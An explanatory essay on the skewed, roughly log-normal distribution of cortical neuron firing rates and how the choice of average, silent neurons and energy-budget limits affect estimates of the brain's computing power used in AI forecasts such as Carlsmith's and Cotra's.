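# Log-normal cortical firing rates and estimates of the brain's computational power

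## Firing rates, averages and the arithmetic of brain-compute estimates

Most neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, fire rarely, while a few fire much more often. Neuroscientists usually describe this spread with a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values. The spread affects estimates of how much computing power a machine would need to do what a human brain does, a question that comes mostly from outside neuroscience. Many of these estimates multiply the number of connections between neurons by an average firing rate. When rates are this unequal, the average depends heavily on how one calculates it and which neurons one includes.

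One widely used estimate of the brain's computational power comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. He drew on conversations with more than 30 experts and compared four ways of making the estimate. He put most weight on the "mechanistic method", which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signalling and uses the firing rate as an input.

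### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. Its dendrites, a tree of fine branches, collect signals from other cells, and its axon, a long fibre, carries the neuron's own signal away. Pumps in the cell's membrane maintain a voltage across it. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in and the voltage jumps. This brief pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon.

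The axon splits into many branches, which meet other neurons at junctions called synapses. A spike that reaches a synapse can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. Release is partly random, and the share of spikes that have any effect ranges from under 10% at some synaptic release sites to over 90% at others. Modellers usually summarise the expected size of the voltage change in one number, the synaptic weight, which changes as the brain learns. The important event here is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, or a "spike through a synapse". A single spike produces thousands of these events, because a typical neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses.

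A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second, averaged over a stated period. One spike per second is 1 hertz (Hz). The rate can depend on the period chosen. For example, a neuron that fires 20 spikes in one second and then stays quiet for 99 seconds has a rate of 20 Hz over the first second and 0.2 Hz over the full 100 seconds. The average firing rate of a population is the arithmetic mean over all its neurons, including silent neurons, which fire so rarely that standard recordings may miss them.

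Even the number of neurons is less certain than textbooks suggest. The usual figure of 86 billion rests on four male brains, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that a sample this small can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. Another study, of five elderly women, reported 61 to 73 billion, and Goriely found no clear explanation for the gap. Roberto Lent, who helped to develop the counting method, defended the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). This disagreement matters little for brain-compute estimates, which mostly count synapses. The number of synapses is more uncertain, with most estimates that Carlsmith found lying between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, a tenfold range.

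### FLOP/s, and why forecasters wanted a figure for the brain

This literature usually measures computing power in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating point operation is one basic arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers that the computer stores in a form like scientific notation. In 2020 a V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000, could perform up to 10¹⁴ of them per second. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the theoretical capacity of a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at over 10²⁰ low-precision FLOP/s, or about 10¹⁵ per chip. By January 2026 the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI (reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, The Decoder, 2026).

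FLOP/s measure only how fast a computer does arithmetic. A computer also has to store numbers and move them to where they are needed. For simulations of mammalian brains, Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the links between chips as bigger hardware bottlenecks than arithmetic. Carlsmith's estimates assume that memory and communication are adequate, so we cannot conclude from them alone that a particular machine could match a brain.

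Interest in estimating the brain's computing power comes largely from attempts to forecast AI. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, two early forecasters, asked when affordable computers would match the brain in computing power. Both recognised that this hardware would do nothing without the right software. Machine learning links the two, because developers now obtain software by training it. Training involves running a system many times, so the computation it takes depends partly on the computation needed to run the system once. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used brain-based estimates for this purpose in the 2020 "biological anchors" forecast, which compared the computation that training a human-level system might take with the amount developers would be able to afford.

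Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error mainly to algorithmic progress, which Cotra estimated at about 30% a year when it was about 200%. The brain figure did not cause the error. Cotra averaged several anchors, some of them exotic, but the forecast barely changes if only the human brain anchor is kept, with a planning horizon of hours to days. A related question is how many AI systems with mind-like traits might exist in the coming decades. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, addresses it partly by converting the projected capacity of AI chips into a number of individuals, and cites earlier attempts, including one by Carlsmith, based on numbers of basic operations.

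### The basic formula

The most common estimate has three factors:

computation per second = synapses × average firing rate × operations per spike through a synapse

Multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate gives the number of spikes through synapses each second across the whole brain. Multiplying that by the number of operations per synaptic event gives operations per second. With round numbers, 10¹⁴ synapses × 1 Hz × 1 operation gives 10¹⁴ operations per second. The estimate falls to 10¹³ if the average rate is 0.1 Hz and rises to 10¹⁵ if it is 10 Hz. Because the estimate is proportional to the rate, an error in the rate changes the estimate by the same factor.

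One operation per event might be enough because, in a simple model, a spike through a synapse only raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by the synaptic weight, and a computer can represent that with one addition. The computer does not need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or does not. The addition also does not have to be very precise. Measurements and models suggest that a synapse has between two and a few dozen distinguishable strengths, and Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would do, rather than the 32 bits of a standard operation.

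The current that a spike sets off at a synapse rises and decays over milliseconds. That time course can affect when the receiving neuron fires, and Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who studies low-power electronics, allowed 40 operations per spike for this alone. Kurzweil at one point allowed 1,000, to cover interactions among signals in the dendrites. Carlsmith's range is 1 to 100, but it covers only one part of the brain's work. A full estimate must also include the computation that determines whether each neuron fires, as well as learning and slower kinds of signalling. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which uses the brain as a unit for measuring a civilisation's total computation, treats the bare count of spikes through synapses as the low end. It puts estimates that include dendrites, chemical modulation and non-neuronal cells orders of magnitude higher.

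The formula also assumes that a synapse requires no computation between incoming spikes, so it counts only the computation triggered by each spike. The firing rate appears in the formula only because of this assumption.

Carlsmith lists about ten published estimates of this type, from the late 1980s onwards, with results between roughly 10¹² and 10¹⁷ in various units of computation. Their limited agreement is only weak evidence that the approach is right, because they differ mainly in the synapse count and firing rate they assume, and any error in the approach would affect them all.

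### What it means for a budget to be "enough"

Carlsmith estimates how much computing power is probably enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform, given the right software. This is not a measurement of the brain's processing speed. The tasks are defined by their inputs and outputs, such as reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and writing a competent review within a week. Whether a machine with that much computing power would be conscious, or would work anything like a brain inside, is a separate question.

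A model that reproduces the brain's signalling shows at most that a certain amount of computation is enough for the brain's tasks, not that it is the minimum. Suppose you want to build a bridge across a river and the only example you know is an old one made of 100,000 bricks. You know that 100,000 bricks are enough, but you cannot tell from the count how many fewer a better design might need. Evolution had to work with living cells and could not start again from scratch, so there may well be ways to do the same tasks with less computation. Paul Christiano, an adviser on the project, expected some exceptions: tasks at which the brain is close to maximally efficient and which occupy most of its resources. For those, the amount of computation the brain uses would be a better guide to the minimum.

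The FLOP/s equivalent of a brain has no definite value until one says what the comparison is for. It could mean the computation needed to do the same tasks by any method, to do them in a brain-like way, or to do them with a system that realistic training could find. These can be very different numbers. For emulation alone, which has to reproduce the brain's internal workings at some chosen level of detail, Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2008 roadmap whose requirements run from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses "brain-equivalents" as a rough reference unit and explicitly denies that one brain-equivalent of FLOP/s would reproduce a human mind.

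*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) restates Carlsmith's overall judgement that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. Both are personal probabilities, and Carlsmith stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

If the formula is read as a claim about how much compute is sufficient, overestimating the firing rate is a less serious error than underestimating it. An overestimate only makes the compute budget larger than necessary, but an underestimate may make it too small to run the model.

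### The log-normal distribution and its two averages

A quantity has a log-normal distribution when its logarithm follows a bell curve. The distribution's two parameters are the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of the natural logarithm. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 0.1 to 1 Hz is as long as the step from 1 to 10 Hz. Log-normal distributions tend to arise when many independent influences multiply, much as bell curves arise when they add.

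The median is the rate that half of the neurons exceed. Half of the logarithms lie above μ, so the median rate is exp(μ). The arithmetic mean is higher:

mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

If σ = 1 and the median is 1 Hz, a neuron one standard deviation above the centre of the bell curve fires at 2.72 Hz, and a neuron one standard deviation below it fires at 0.37 Hz. On the logarithmic scale these rates average to the median, but their arithmetic mean is 1.54 Hz, because the fast neuron's rate is further above the median than the slow neuron's is below it. Every such pair raises the mean, and pairs further from the centre raise it more. Over the whole curve, the mean exceeds the median by a factor of exp(σ²/2), which depends only on σ.

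| σ | Rates of the middle two-thirds of neurons, if the median is 1 Hz | Mean ÷ median | Share of neurons below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 to 1.65 Hz | 1.13 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.37 to 2.7 Hz | 1.65 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.14 to 7.4 Hz | 7.4 | 84% |

The gap between the mean and median firing rates grows quickly with σ, because their ratio depends on σ squared. At σ = 0.5, the choice between them hardly matters. At σ = 2, about five in six neurons fire more slowly than the mean, so the mean is far above the rate of a typical neuron.

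Averaging the logarithms of firing rates and converting back gives the geometric mean, which for a log-normal distribution equals the median, not the arithmetic mean. Some authors also quote σ in base-10 logarithms, where a value of 1 corresponds to 2.3 in the natural logarithms used here and makes the mean 14 times the median. Neurons that produce no spikes during a recording have a rate of zero, which has no logarithm, so researchers have to leave them out of the fit or treat them separately, and leaving them out of the average raises it.

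The choice of average changes the estimate substantially. With 10¹⁴ synapses, one operation per event, a median rate of 1 Hz and σ = 2, using the median gives 10¹⁴ operations per second, while using the mean gives 7.4 × 10¹⁴ for the same neurons. A reliable estimate therefore requires knowing which average belongs in the formula and what its value is in the human brain.

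## How unequal cortical firing rates are

The gap between the mean and median firing rates depends on how widely rates vary, so its size has to be measured from recordings. Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008) reported in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* that rates across a population of neurons follow a log-normal distribution, and believed they were the first to do so. Earlier studies had usually reported an exponential distribution, which peaks at zero and falls steadily.

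### Recordings from the auditory cortex of awake rats

The team recorded from the primary auditory cortex of rats whose heads were held still. They pressed the tip of a glass pipette against one cell at a time, a technique called cell-attached recording. Electrical resistance rises when the tip touches a cell, so the experimenter can find a neuron even if it is not firing. A conventional metal electrode detects a neuron only through its spikes, so experimenters who use one tend to settle on active cells.

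Among 145 neurons, the median rate just before each tone was 2.8 Hz and the mean was 4.9 Hz. The 23 fastest neurons, about 16% of the sample, each fired above 9.5 Hz and together produced half of the spikes.

These numbers allow a simple check of the log-normal description. The mean is 1.75 times the median, and in a log-normal distribution that ratio equals exp(σ²/2), so

σ = √(2 ln 1.75) ≈ 1.06

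To find which neurons produce half the spikes, we weight each neuron by its rate. For a log-normal distribution, this weighting moves the bell curve of logarithms to the right by σ² and leaves its shape unchanged. Half the spikes therefore come from neurons whose logarithm lies more than σ² above the original centre, which is σ standard deviations. If Φ(σ) is the share of a bell curve that lies below that point, then

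share of neurons producing half the spikes = 1 − Φ(σ) ≈ 14.5%

The predicted values, 21 of the 145 neurons and a cut-off of about 8.6 Hz, are close to the observed 23 neurons and 9.5 Hz.

Playing sounds changed the mean firing rate much more than the median, because most of the extra spikes came from a few neurons. During the first half of a tone the mean rose to 7.0 Hz, but the median rates during and after tones stayed between 2.0 and 2.7 Hz. For every sound, fewer than 5% of the responses in any 50-millisecond window exceeded the background rate by more than 20 Hz. Half of the neurons showed no detectable response to any of the simple sounds.

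The fit is less informative about very slow neurons. Hromádka and colleagues accepted a cell only if it fired at least once, to be sure it was a neuron, so their sample excluded completely silent ones. They also grouped the trials by pitch, which gave four or five rates per neuron, and left out rates of zero when fitting the curve. Their counts imply that they dropped about 126 of 693 values, or 18%. Some of those zeros probably reflect short observation times. With eight trials, the minimum they accepted, the windows before the tones add up to only 0.4 seconds, so a single spike gives a rate of 2.5 Hz. They argued that the shortage of nearly silent neurons was real because their method does not favour active cells, but the omitted zeros weaken that argument.

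The seven most responsive neurons all had narrow spikes, which are typical of fast-firing inhibitory interneurons, cells that suppress their neighbours' activity. Part of the spread in firing rates may therefore come from mixing two types of cell.

### Other areas, species and brain states

Buzsáki and Mizuseki (2014), in *The log-dynamic brain*, reviewed recordings from many parts of the cortex and found that the average firing rates of individual neurons span at least four orders of magnitude, for example from 0.01 to 100 Hz. When they removed the seven narrow-spiking cells from the rat auditory data, the distribution was still skewed and looked almost the same as in studies that had separated excitatory cells from interneurons. A mixture of cell types therefore cannot fully explain the skew.

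Their examples include more than 5,000 neurons from the rat hippocampus and neighbouring entorhinal cortex, areas involved in memory and navigation, and 687 from the rat prefrontal cortex. Another 3,206 come from the parietal cortex of macaque monkeys. The human data cover 917 neurons from several cortical areas, recorded while patients performed tasks, and 236 from the temporal lobe during sleep. Firing rates in all these datasets follow log-normal or similar distributions, although the recording methods differ and some of the datasets mix excitatory and inhibitory cells.

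The skew could arise because each situation activates a different small group of neurons, or because some neurons are persistently more active than others. Buzsáki and Mizuseki favour the second explanation. The same neurons tend to fire fast during exploration, quiet waking, and both REM and non-REM sleep. Their rates while a rat sleeps in its home cage also correlate with their rates when it later explores an unfamiliar maze. A neuron's rate can still change a great deal, but a tenfold change covers only one of the four orders of magnitude that firing rates span.

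The shape of the distribution changes with brain state. Levenstein and Okun (2022) report in *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* that it stretches when an animal passes from non-REM to REM sleep, or from low to high arousal while awake. Neurons mostly keep their rank by firing rate as this happens, so a recording made in one state is better for predicting which neurons will fire fast in another state than for predicting the average rate there.

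Buzsáki and Mizuseki suggest that the fast-firing minority of neurons forms a strongly connected backbone that can handle most situations, but that full accuracy also requires the slow-firing majority. Some evidence supports the claim that fast-firing neurons are strongly connected. In mice, for example, neurons carrying a marker of recent high activity were more likely than others to connect to each other. But their review includes no direct measurement of how much performance would suffer without the slow neurons.

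Newer recordings cover far more cells. *A prefrontal cortex map based on single-neuron activity* (2026) profiled over 24,000 neurons in awake mice and found that slow, regular firing is characteristic of the prefrontal cortex, an area important for planning and decisions. But neurons whose activity tracked the animal's choice were unusually common among the fast-firing cells. Because firing differs between areas, an average from one sensory area may not apply to the whole cortex.

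Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles with hundreds of recording sites, can now record many neurons at once in people. These recordings are made during surgery, which limits what they can tell us about a healthy brain. For *Laminar organization of cellular microcircuits modulating human interictal epileptiform discharges* (2026), surgeons placed probes with 384 active electrodes in the cortex of awake patients with drug-resistant epilepsy, in tissue that they then removed to treat the epilepsy. The study concerns abnormal bursts of activity between seizures, so its firing rates are a doubtful basis for a normal human average. Like all electrodes that detect neurons by their spikes, these probes also miss cells that stay silent.

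### How many neurons are silent?

For most of the field's history, researchers slowly advanced a single metal electrode through the cortex until they found a neuron firing vigorously. Hundreds of neurons lie within about 50 micrometres of the electrode's tip, close enough to detect, yet researchers had to search for active ones. Shoham and colleagues, whose argument Levenstein and Okun discuss, suggested that over 90% of cortical neurons might be silent. Neuroscientists came to call these undetected neurons the cortex's "dark matter".

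The average firing rate across all neurons depends on the share that are silent. Suppose the neurons an electrode detects have a mean rate of 5 Hz. If they are only 10% of all neurons and the rest are silent, the population average is 0.5 Hz. If only 13% of all neurons are silent, the average is 4.35 Hz, almost nine times as high.

Direct evidence favours the smaller share of silent neurons. O'Connor and colleagues placed pipettes against individual cells in the barrel cortex of mice, which processes touch from the whiskers. Of 106 neurons, 14 (13%) fired below 0.01 Hz, the study's limit for silence. Allowing for chance gives a range of roughly 8% to 21%, so sampling error cannot explain the gap between this result and a figure of 90%. However, the sample comes from one area of one species, and it would be misleading if pipettes attached more easily to active neurons.

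Levenstein and Okun argue that the "dark matter" problem of missing neurons is a "non-problem" because most of these neurons simply fire slowly. An anatomical estimate suggests that Neuropixels probes should detect about twice as many neurons as researchers can identify. The recordings also contain spikes that software cannot assign to any one cell, equal to about 20% to 50% of the number it can assign. If the unidentified half of the neurons fire about as rarely as the slower half of the identified ones, these unassigned spikes are more than enough to account for them.

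Researchers typically identify between one and six neurons near an electrode, at least ten times fewer than the tissue within 50 micrometres contains. *Post-explant profiling of subcellular-scale carbon fiber intracortical electrodes and surrounding neurons* (2023) describes this mismatch as unresolved. Some of the missing neurons may be silent, but long-term implants also damage the tissue around them, and one study found 60% fewer neurons within 50 micrometres. Weak sorting methods may also lower the count, as may clusters that combine spikes from several similar cells. A low count from an implanted electrode is therefore poor evidence that the remaining neurons are silent, so the cell-by-cell recordings from barrel cortex deserve more weight.

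Spike-sorting software also introduces error. *Efficient and reliable spike sorting from neural recordings* (2025) explains that when the spikes of several neurons are merged, they appear to come from one neuron whose rate is the sum of theirs. If neurons firing at 1, 2 and 3 Hz are merged, the measured average is 6 Hz, while the true average is 2 Hz. Slow neurons are especially likely to disappear in this way. Merging them raises the measured average, as does missing silent cells.

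### Log-normal or gamma?

"Log-normal" is a convenient label for a distribution whose exact shape is disputed. Levenstein and Okun cite an earlier comparison by Wohrer and colleagues, which tested log-normal and gamma distributions on eight datasets and found a five-to-three split between them. In *Sleep Promotes, and Sleep Loss Inhibits, Selective Changes in Firing Rate* (2018), the logarithms of rates in the visual cortex were closer to a normal distribution than the rates themselves, but three of the four groups still failed a statistical test of normality.

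A gamma distribution has a shape parameter α and a scale parameter θ, and the density at rate r is proportional to

r^(α − 1) × exp(−r/θ)

When α is below 1, many neurons have firing rates near zero. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is a lopsided bell with a longer tail of slow-firing neurons than of fast-firing ones, whereas a log-normal curve is symmetrical.

Levenstein and Okun compared juxtacellular and Neuropixels recordings using Lorenz curves, which economists use to show income inequality. Here the curve shows what share of all spikes the slowest 10% of neurons produce, then the slowest 20%, and so on. In the juxtacellular recordings, made in the barrel cortex with a pipette beside the cell, the slowest half of the neurons produced 4.1% of the spikes. In a large set of Neuropixels recordings from the visual cortex, the slowest half produced 8.7%. The share could be higher there if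 the probes miss slow neurons, but the two datasets also come from different areas, and the mice were behaving differently.

The gamma distribution closely matched the barrel cortex curve for neurons that were not silent, and no log-normal distribution did. The calculation used for the auditory cortex shows why. In any log-normal distribution, the slowest half of the neurons produces a share of spikes equal to 1 − Φ(σ), and the same share of neurons, counted from the fastest, produces half the spikes. If the slowest half produces 4.1% of the spikes, then the fastest 4.1% of neurons must produce half. With the gamma parameters that Levenstein and Okun report, α ≈ 0.38 and θ ≈ 22.3 Hz, it takes about the fastest 10% to produce half, so the fast neurons are less extreme than a log-normal with the same slow half would require.

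This difference can affect the average. The mean of a gamma distribution is αθ, so the fit implies a mean of about 8.5 Hz for the non-silent neurons, while their median is about 2.9 Hz. If rates are drawn from this distribution, those below 0.01 Hz are excluded, and a log-normal is fitted by matching the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms, the fitted mean is about 18 Hz, roughly twice the true one. The log-normal is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so the wide spread among slow neurons produces an equally wide spread among fast ones. Averaging the measured rates directly avoids this error.

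Levenstein and Okun do not claim that gamma is the one correct distribution, and a formula with more parameters might fit even better. They estimate that in mouse sensory cortex about 15% of neurons are silent, 25% fire between 0.01 and 1 Hz, and 25% fire above 10 Hz, which leaves about 35% between 1 and 10 Hz.

Computer simulations suggest what live recordings may miss. In *Self-organized and self-sustained ensemble activity patterns* (2025), a model of the mouse motor cortex produced log-normal rates plus an extra group of very slow neurons, 3% of those that fired, which spiked between once every 20 seconds and about once every six minutes. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (2026) describes a detailed model of rat cortex in which rates were approximately log-normal, with means around 1 Hz for most groups of neurons. Those means depended on the model's settings,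 so they are not independent measurements of the average rate. The same paper cites a review of recordings in live animals, which found that most evidence favours long-tailed distributions with peaks just below 1 Hz. Such a distribution can still have a mean of several hertz, because the long tail raises the mean.

### Why a few neurons fire so much

Theorists had worked out the leading explanation for unequal firing rates by 2011, and Levenstein and Okun review it. It starts with ordinary differences in input and doesn't require a special group of fast neurons. A cortical neuron adds up roughly independent signals from thousands of others, so average inputs should follow a bell curve across neurons.

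Excitatory and inhibitory signals nearly cancel, which keeps a typical neuron's average voltage below the threshold for a spike. The neuron fires only when a chance fluctuation carries the voltage over the threshold. Large enough fluctuations are very rare when the average is far below the threshold but become much more common when it moves a little closer, so the curve of firing rate against input bends upwards.

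This curve turns symmetrical inputs into skewed firing rates. Suppose that a neuron with average input fires at 2.8 Hz, and that each increase of one standard deviation in input multiplies the rate by 2.9. A neuron one standard deviation below the average then fires at about 1 Hz, one standard deviation above at about 8 Hz, and two above at about 23 Hz. If equal steps in input always multiplied the rate by the same factor, the rates would be exactly log-normal.

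In real neurons, the firing rate falls faster than this rule predicts as input drops far below the threshold. Near and above the threshold, the curve of rate against input straightens, so additional input adds to the rate instead of multiplying it. Together, these effects produce more very slow neurons and fewer very fast ones than in a log-normal distribution. This agrees with the left skew that Levenstein and Okun found in the logarithms of measured rates.

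Petersen and Berg (2016), in *Lognormal firing rate distribution reveals prominent fluctuation–driven regime in spinal motor networks*, tested the mechanism in the spinal cord of turtles. They measured voltages inside 68 neurons during activity that would normally produce scratching movements. Many of the neurons had skewed firing rates that came close to a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Neurons with higher average rates tended to skew the other way on that scale, as expected if their inputs held them closer to or above the threshold. These results describe how each neuron's rate changed over time, so they support the proposed response curve more directly than they explain differences between cortical neurons. They also suggest that skewed rates do not depend on anything peculiar to the cortex.

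Another possible explanation is that the skew in firing rates comes from the skew in synaptic strengths, which also follow a roughly log-normal distribution. Strengths could become log-normal if each change to a synapse is a percentage of its current strength rather than a fixed amount, because successive changes then multiply.

Koulakov, Hromádka and Zador (2008), in *Correlated connectivity and the distribution of firing rates in the neocortex*, showed that variation in synaptic strength does not by itself produce log-normal firing rates. In their simplest model, neurons connect at random and each neuron's rate is proportional to its input. Every neuron receives a mixture of strong and weak synapses, so the differences largely average out and the firing rates follow a bell curve. To obtain log-normal rates, they proposed that strong connections are correlated, so that some neurons receive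 consistently stronger inputs than others. A learning rule that strengthens connections between active neurons could create this pattern.

The two explanations differ mainly over how a neuron responds to its input. The problem that Koulakov and colleagues set out to solve arises because their model has a straight response curve. If the curve bends upward, randomly connected neurons already have skewed rates. Evidence for fluctuation-driven firing makes the upward-bending curve the better starting point, but it does not rule out correlated connections. Lasting differences in wiring, excitability or the balance of excitation and inhibition could all determine how close a neuron is to its threshold, and so help explain why the same neurons remain fast across situations.

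## The average firing rate in Carlsmith's and Cotra's estimates

Recordings from rodent cortex give average firing rates of several hertz. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, which Cotra's forecast draws on, uses 1 Hz or less, mainly because of an argument about energy.

### The rates that early estimates assumed

Early estimates were often informal and gave little support for the firing rates they used. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by about 10 impulses per second and got 10¹⁶ synaptic operations per second. A year later the engineer Carver Mead also assumed about 10 Hz. He published a figure of 10¹⁶ operations per second, but his 10¹⁶ synapses should have given 10¹⁷. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used 100 Hz in 1998, and in 1999 Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations per second for each of 10¹⁴ connections. Carlsmith, who collected these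 figures, considers 100 Hz too high for an average.

Rates of 100 Hz or more are closer to a neuron's maximum firing rate than to its usual rate. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to recover after each spike. Kurzweil's 2005 estimate started from a reset time of five milliseconds, which allows at most 200 spikes per second, and applied that rate to every connection in the brain.

### Lennie's energy budget

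The brain's energy supply limits how often its neurons can fire. A spike lets sodium ions into the cell, and pumps in the membrane then have to push them out. *Metabolic cost as a unifying principle governing neuronal biophysics* explains that the pumps use one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, for every three sodium ions they remove, so the energy a spike uses depends directly on how much sodium enters.

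Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, divided the energy available for spikes in the human cortex by the energy one spike uses. The result is an arithmetic mean firing rate over all neurons, including silent ones, and it does not depend on how unevenly spikes are distributed across neurons.

To find how much energy a spike uses, Lennie scaled up David Attwell and Simon Laughlin's analysis of rat neurons. An average human cortical neuron makes about 17,500 synapses and has 100 mm of axon within the cortex. Lennie assumed that half of the spikes reaching a synapse release no transmitter. One spike then uses 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP molecules. The currents it sets off in receiving neurons account for 52% of this, and carrying the spike through the cell and along its axon accounts for 39%. The rest is used to release and recycle transmitter.

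The supply side starts from brain scans. The cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute, which for 475 grams of tissue yields 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules per minute. Drugs that block the pumps cut energy use by about half, so the pumps use about 1.7 × 10²¹. Maintaining the resting voltage of neurons and their supporting cells takes 1.3 × 10²¹, which leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ for pumping ions after spikes. That pumping costs 2.2 × 10⁹ ATP per spike, and the cortex has 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons:

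average firing rate = 3.9 × 10²⁰ ÷ (60 × 2.2 × 10⁹ × 1.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.16 Hz

This is about one spike every six seconds. If an active neuron fires 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, the budget allows only one neuron in 312 to be active at a time.

*Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, treats the use of both 2.2 and 2.4 billion ATP per spike as a small error. The two figures are consistent, because the lower one excludes the ATP used to release and recycle transmitter, which the sodium pumps do not consume.

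A more serious weakness is that the energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers. Lennie's supplement recalculates the average after changing one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Main value | Alternative | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps' share of energy | 50% | 40% | 0.02 Hz |
| Pumps' share of energy | 50% | 60% | 0.30 Hz |
| Glucose use (micromoles per gram per minute) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.51 Hz |
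| Synaptic failure rate | 50% | 20% | 0.12 Hz |
| Synaptic failure rate | 50% | 80% | 0.24 Hz |
| Thickness of axons and dendrites | as in rodents | 25% greater | 0.26 Hz |

Published values for the pumps' share run from 40% to 60%, and that range alone changes the estimated average rate fifteenfold, although Lennie concluded that no single source of error has a large effect. When Lennie changed several assumptions together, all in directions that understate the energy spikes use or increase the energy available, the average rose to 0.94 Hz.

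A cruder calculation avoids the subtraction. If the cortex used all its energy for spikes, and each spike took 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP molecules, its neurons could fire at an average of about 1.2 Hz. A higher average is possible only if spikes use less energy than Lennie estimated or the cortex uses more than the scans suggest. Lennie calculated that an average of 100 Hz would require 79 times the normal energy supply, so Bostrom's and Kurzweil's rates would require far more energy than the cortex receives even if his estimate of the energy per spike were ten times too high.

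Lennie's budget attributes less than 15% of cortical energy to spikes, but other budgets attribute much more. A 2012 budget by Howarth and colleagues, which Carlsmith cites, attributes 16% to spikes themselves, 44% to synaptic processes and 15% to resting voltages. If human cortex used 60% of its energy on spikes and their effects, at Lennie's figure for energy per spike, the average firing rate would be about 0.75 Hz. The share is not independent evidence of the rate, because a cortex that fires faster also uses a larger share of its energy on spikes.

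The estimate of energy per spike could also be too high. Attwell and Laughlin multiplied the minimum sodium entry by four, because sodium and potassium channels are open at the same time and their currents partly cancel. Lennie's estimate of the energy needed to carry a spike builds on theirs. Without the factor of four, that energy would fall to a quarter, but the average firing rate would rise only from 0.16 to about 0.23 Hz, because synapses use more than half of the total energy per spike.

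### Why recordings give higher averages

Lennie's energy-based estimate conflicts with the rodent recordings. The rat average of 4.9 Hz is about 30 times his main estimate and five times his generous one. The gamma distribution that Levenstein and Okun fitted to firing rates in mouse barrel cortex implies an average of about 7.4 Hz when the 13% of neurons that were silent are included.

Differences between species explain part of the gap. Lennie estimates that a spike uses 3.3 times as much energy in human cortex as in rat cortex, while human cortex uses a third as much energy per gram. Human cortex also has about 2.5 times fewer neurons in the same volume, which leaves more of that energy for each neuron. If both species spend the same share of energy on spikes, these figures imply that human neurons fire about a quarter as often as rat neurons. A rat average of 4.9 Hz would then mean about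 1.2 Hz in people.

But 1.2 Hz is also the rate at which spikes would use all the energy available to human cortex. By the same accounting, an average of 4.9 Hz in rats would leave no energy for resting voltages or anything else. The recordings and the energy estimates therefore conflict in rats too, so species differences cannot fully explain the conflict. Either the recordings overstate the average for the whole cortex, or the estimated energy per spike is too high.

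Lennie suspected that recordings over-represent active neurons, a bias that is much weaker with the cell-attached method. However, the rodent averages come from sensory areas, which Lennie describes as among the most metabolically active parts of the cortex. Applying these averages to the whole cortex could overstate its average firing rate, even if the sampled neurons are typical of their areas.

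Differences between cell types affect the estimate less. Lennie's calculation treats all neurons as pyramidal cells, the main excitatory type, which make up 85% to 90% of the total. If the remaining cells produced half of all spikes and used half as much energy per spike as pyramidal cells, the average energy per spike would fall by a quarter and the estimated rate would rise to only 0.21 Hz.

The evidence suggests a human average between a few tenths of a hertz and perhaps 2 Hz. Lennie's estimate of 0.16 Hz depends too heavily on the pumps' share of energy use to be precise, but it would have to be much further off for the human average to be 5 Hz. Even if spikes and their effects used 60% of the cortex's energy, an average of 5 Hz would require each spike to use only about a seventh of the energy Lennie calculated.

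### From AI Impacts' range to Carlsmith's

Carlsmith's choice of rate started from AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* (2015), which gives a best guess of 0.1 to 2 Hz for the whole brain. One of its two arguments extends Lennie's cortical estimate to the rest of the brain. It assumes that energy use is proportional to volume times firing rate, and that the cortex has 80% of the brain's volume and uses 44% of its energy:

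whole-brain rate = 0.8 × 0.16 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.29 Hz

Starting from 1 Hz in the cortex instead gives 1.8 Hz. However, Lennie's 44% is based on a cortex that makes up about 37% of the brain, while the 80% comes from a measurement in which the cortex had roughly twice that volume. Using 37% as the cortex's share of the brain in both places lowers the results to 0.13 and 0.84 Hz.

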